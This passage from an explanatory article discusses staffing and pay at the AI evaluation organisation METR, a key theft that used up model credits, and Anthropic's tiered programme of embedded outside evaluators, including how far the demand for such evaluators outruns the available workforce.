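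The programmes added to the list in early November include two for experienced people. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and Anthropic's residency, which lasts six weeks to six months, is for established technical leaders. These programmes could help with the skills shortage sooner than courses for graduates, because their participants already know how to lead a project or an investigation. But a senior security engineer has to be willing to leave a good job for a temporary place, and the list doesn't show how many people applied or how many participants later took safety jobs.

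METR's pay also favours research over operations. In June 2026 it was advertising for an engineer to run the cloud systems on which it tests models. The job required at least eight years' experience and included managing user accounts and fixing colleagues' technical problems. The minimum salary was the same as for a researcher, but the maximum, $428,581, was 15% lower. METR's offer to pay exceptional people more than the stated range appeared only in the researcher's ad.

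METR may have set a lower maximum because researchers with offers from AI labs are more expensive to hire than cloud engineers, who can find similar work at thousands of companies. The lower maximum therefore doesn't prove that METR respects the job less. But the ad, first posted in March, was still up in June, so METR may have had trouble finding an engineer who met its requirements and wanted to work on AI evaluation.

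A failure can suddenly make operations work visible. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models through METR's account. According to Ottenheimer, they used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. That is more than METR offered to pay its cloud engineer for a year. METR may have received those credits free, and nobody has shown that one more engineer would have caught the theft. Still, a manager who saw that figure would probably find it easier to justify the next operations salary.

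### More work for outside evaluators

Demand for evaluators is likely to grow faster than METR's staff. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. The six METR employees it announced in October have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. OpenAI also said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

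METR does not have enough staff to supply every lab on these terms. Earlier in 2026 it studied risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six evaluators at each of the four would mean 24 people, almost as many as the 25 technical staff METR listed in November. That would leave hardly anyone to develop new tests or investigate incidents elsewhere.

Six people may not be enough for one lab, either. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. Krell expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with an employee's access. If he is right, the four companies would need several times as many evaluators as METR employs.

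Labs can also use evaluators other than METR. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. A large consulting firm may be able to add evaluators faster than METR because it can move staff from other projects, as Anthropic did with its product engineers. But those staff would have to learn how frontier models behave, and a firm that wants more business from a lab has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

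Anthropic plans to give evaluators different amounts of freedom, in three tiers. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR has third-tier access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. For researchers who care about publishing, an evaluator's tier could matter as much as salary when they choose an employer.

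The labs' promises are voluntary, so an evaluation organisation that hires 50 people to meet them could lose the work if a lab changed its mind. Audits due in Illinois in 2028 should provide steadier demand, because a legal requirement is harder for a company to drop. But that deadline leaves little time to train people. METR already wants eight years' experience from the person who runs its servers, and an engineer who begins learning the work in early 2027 will have at most two years' experience when the first audits are due.
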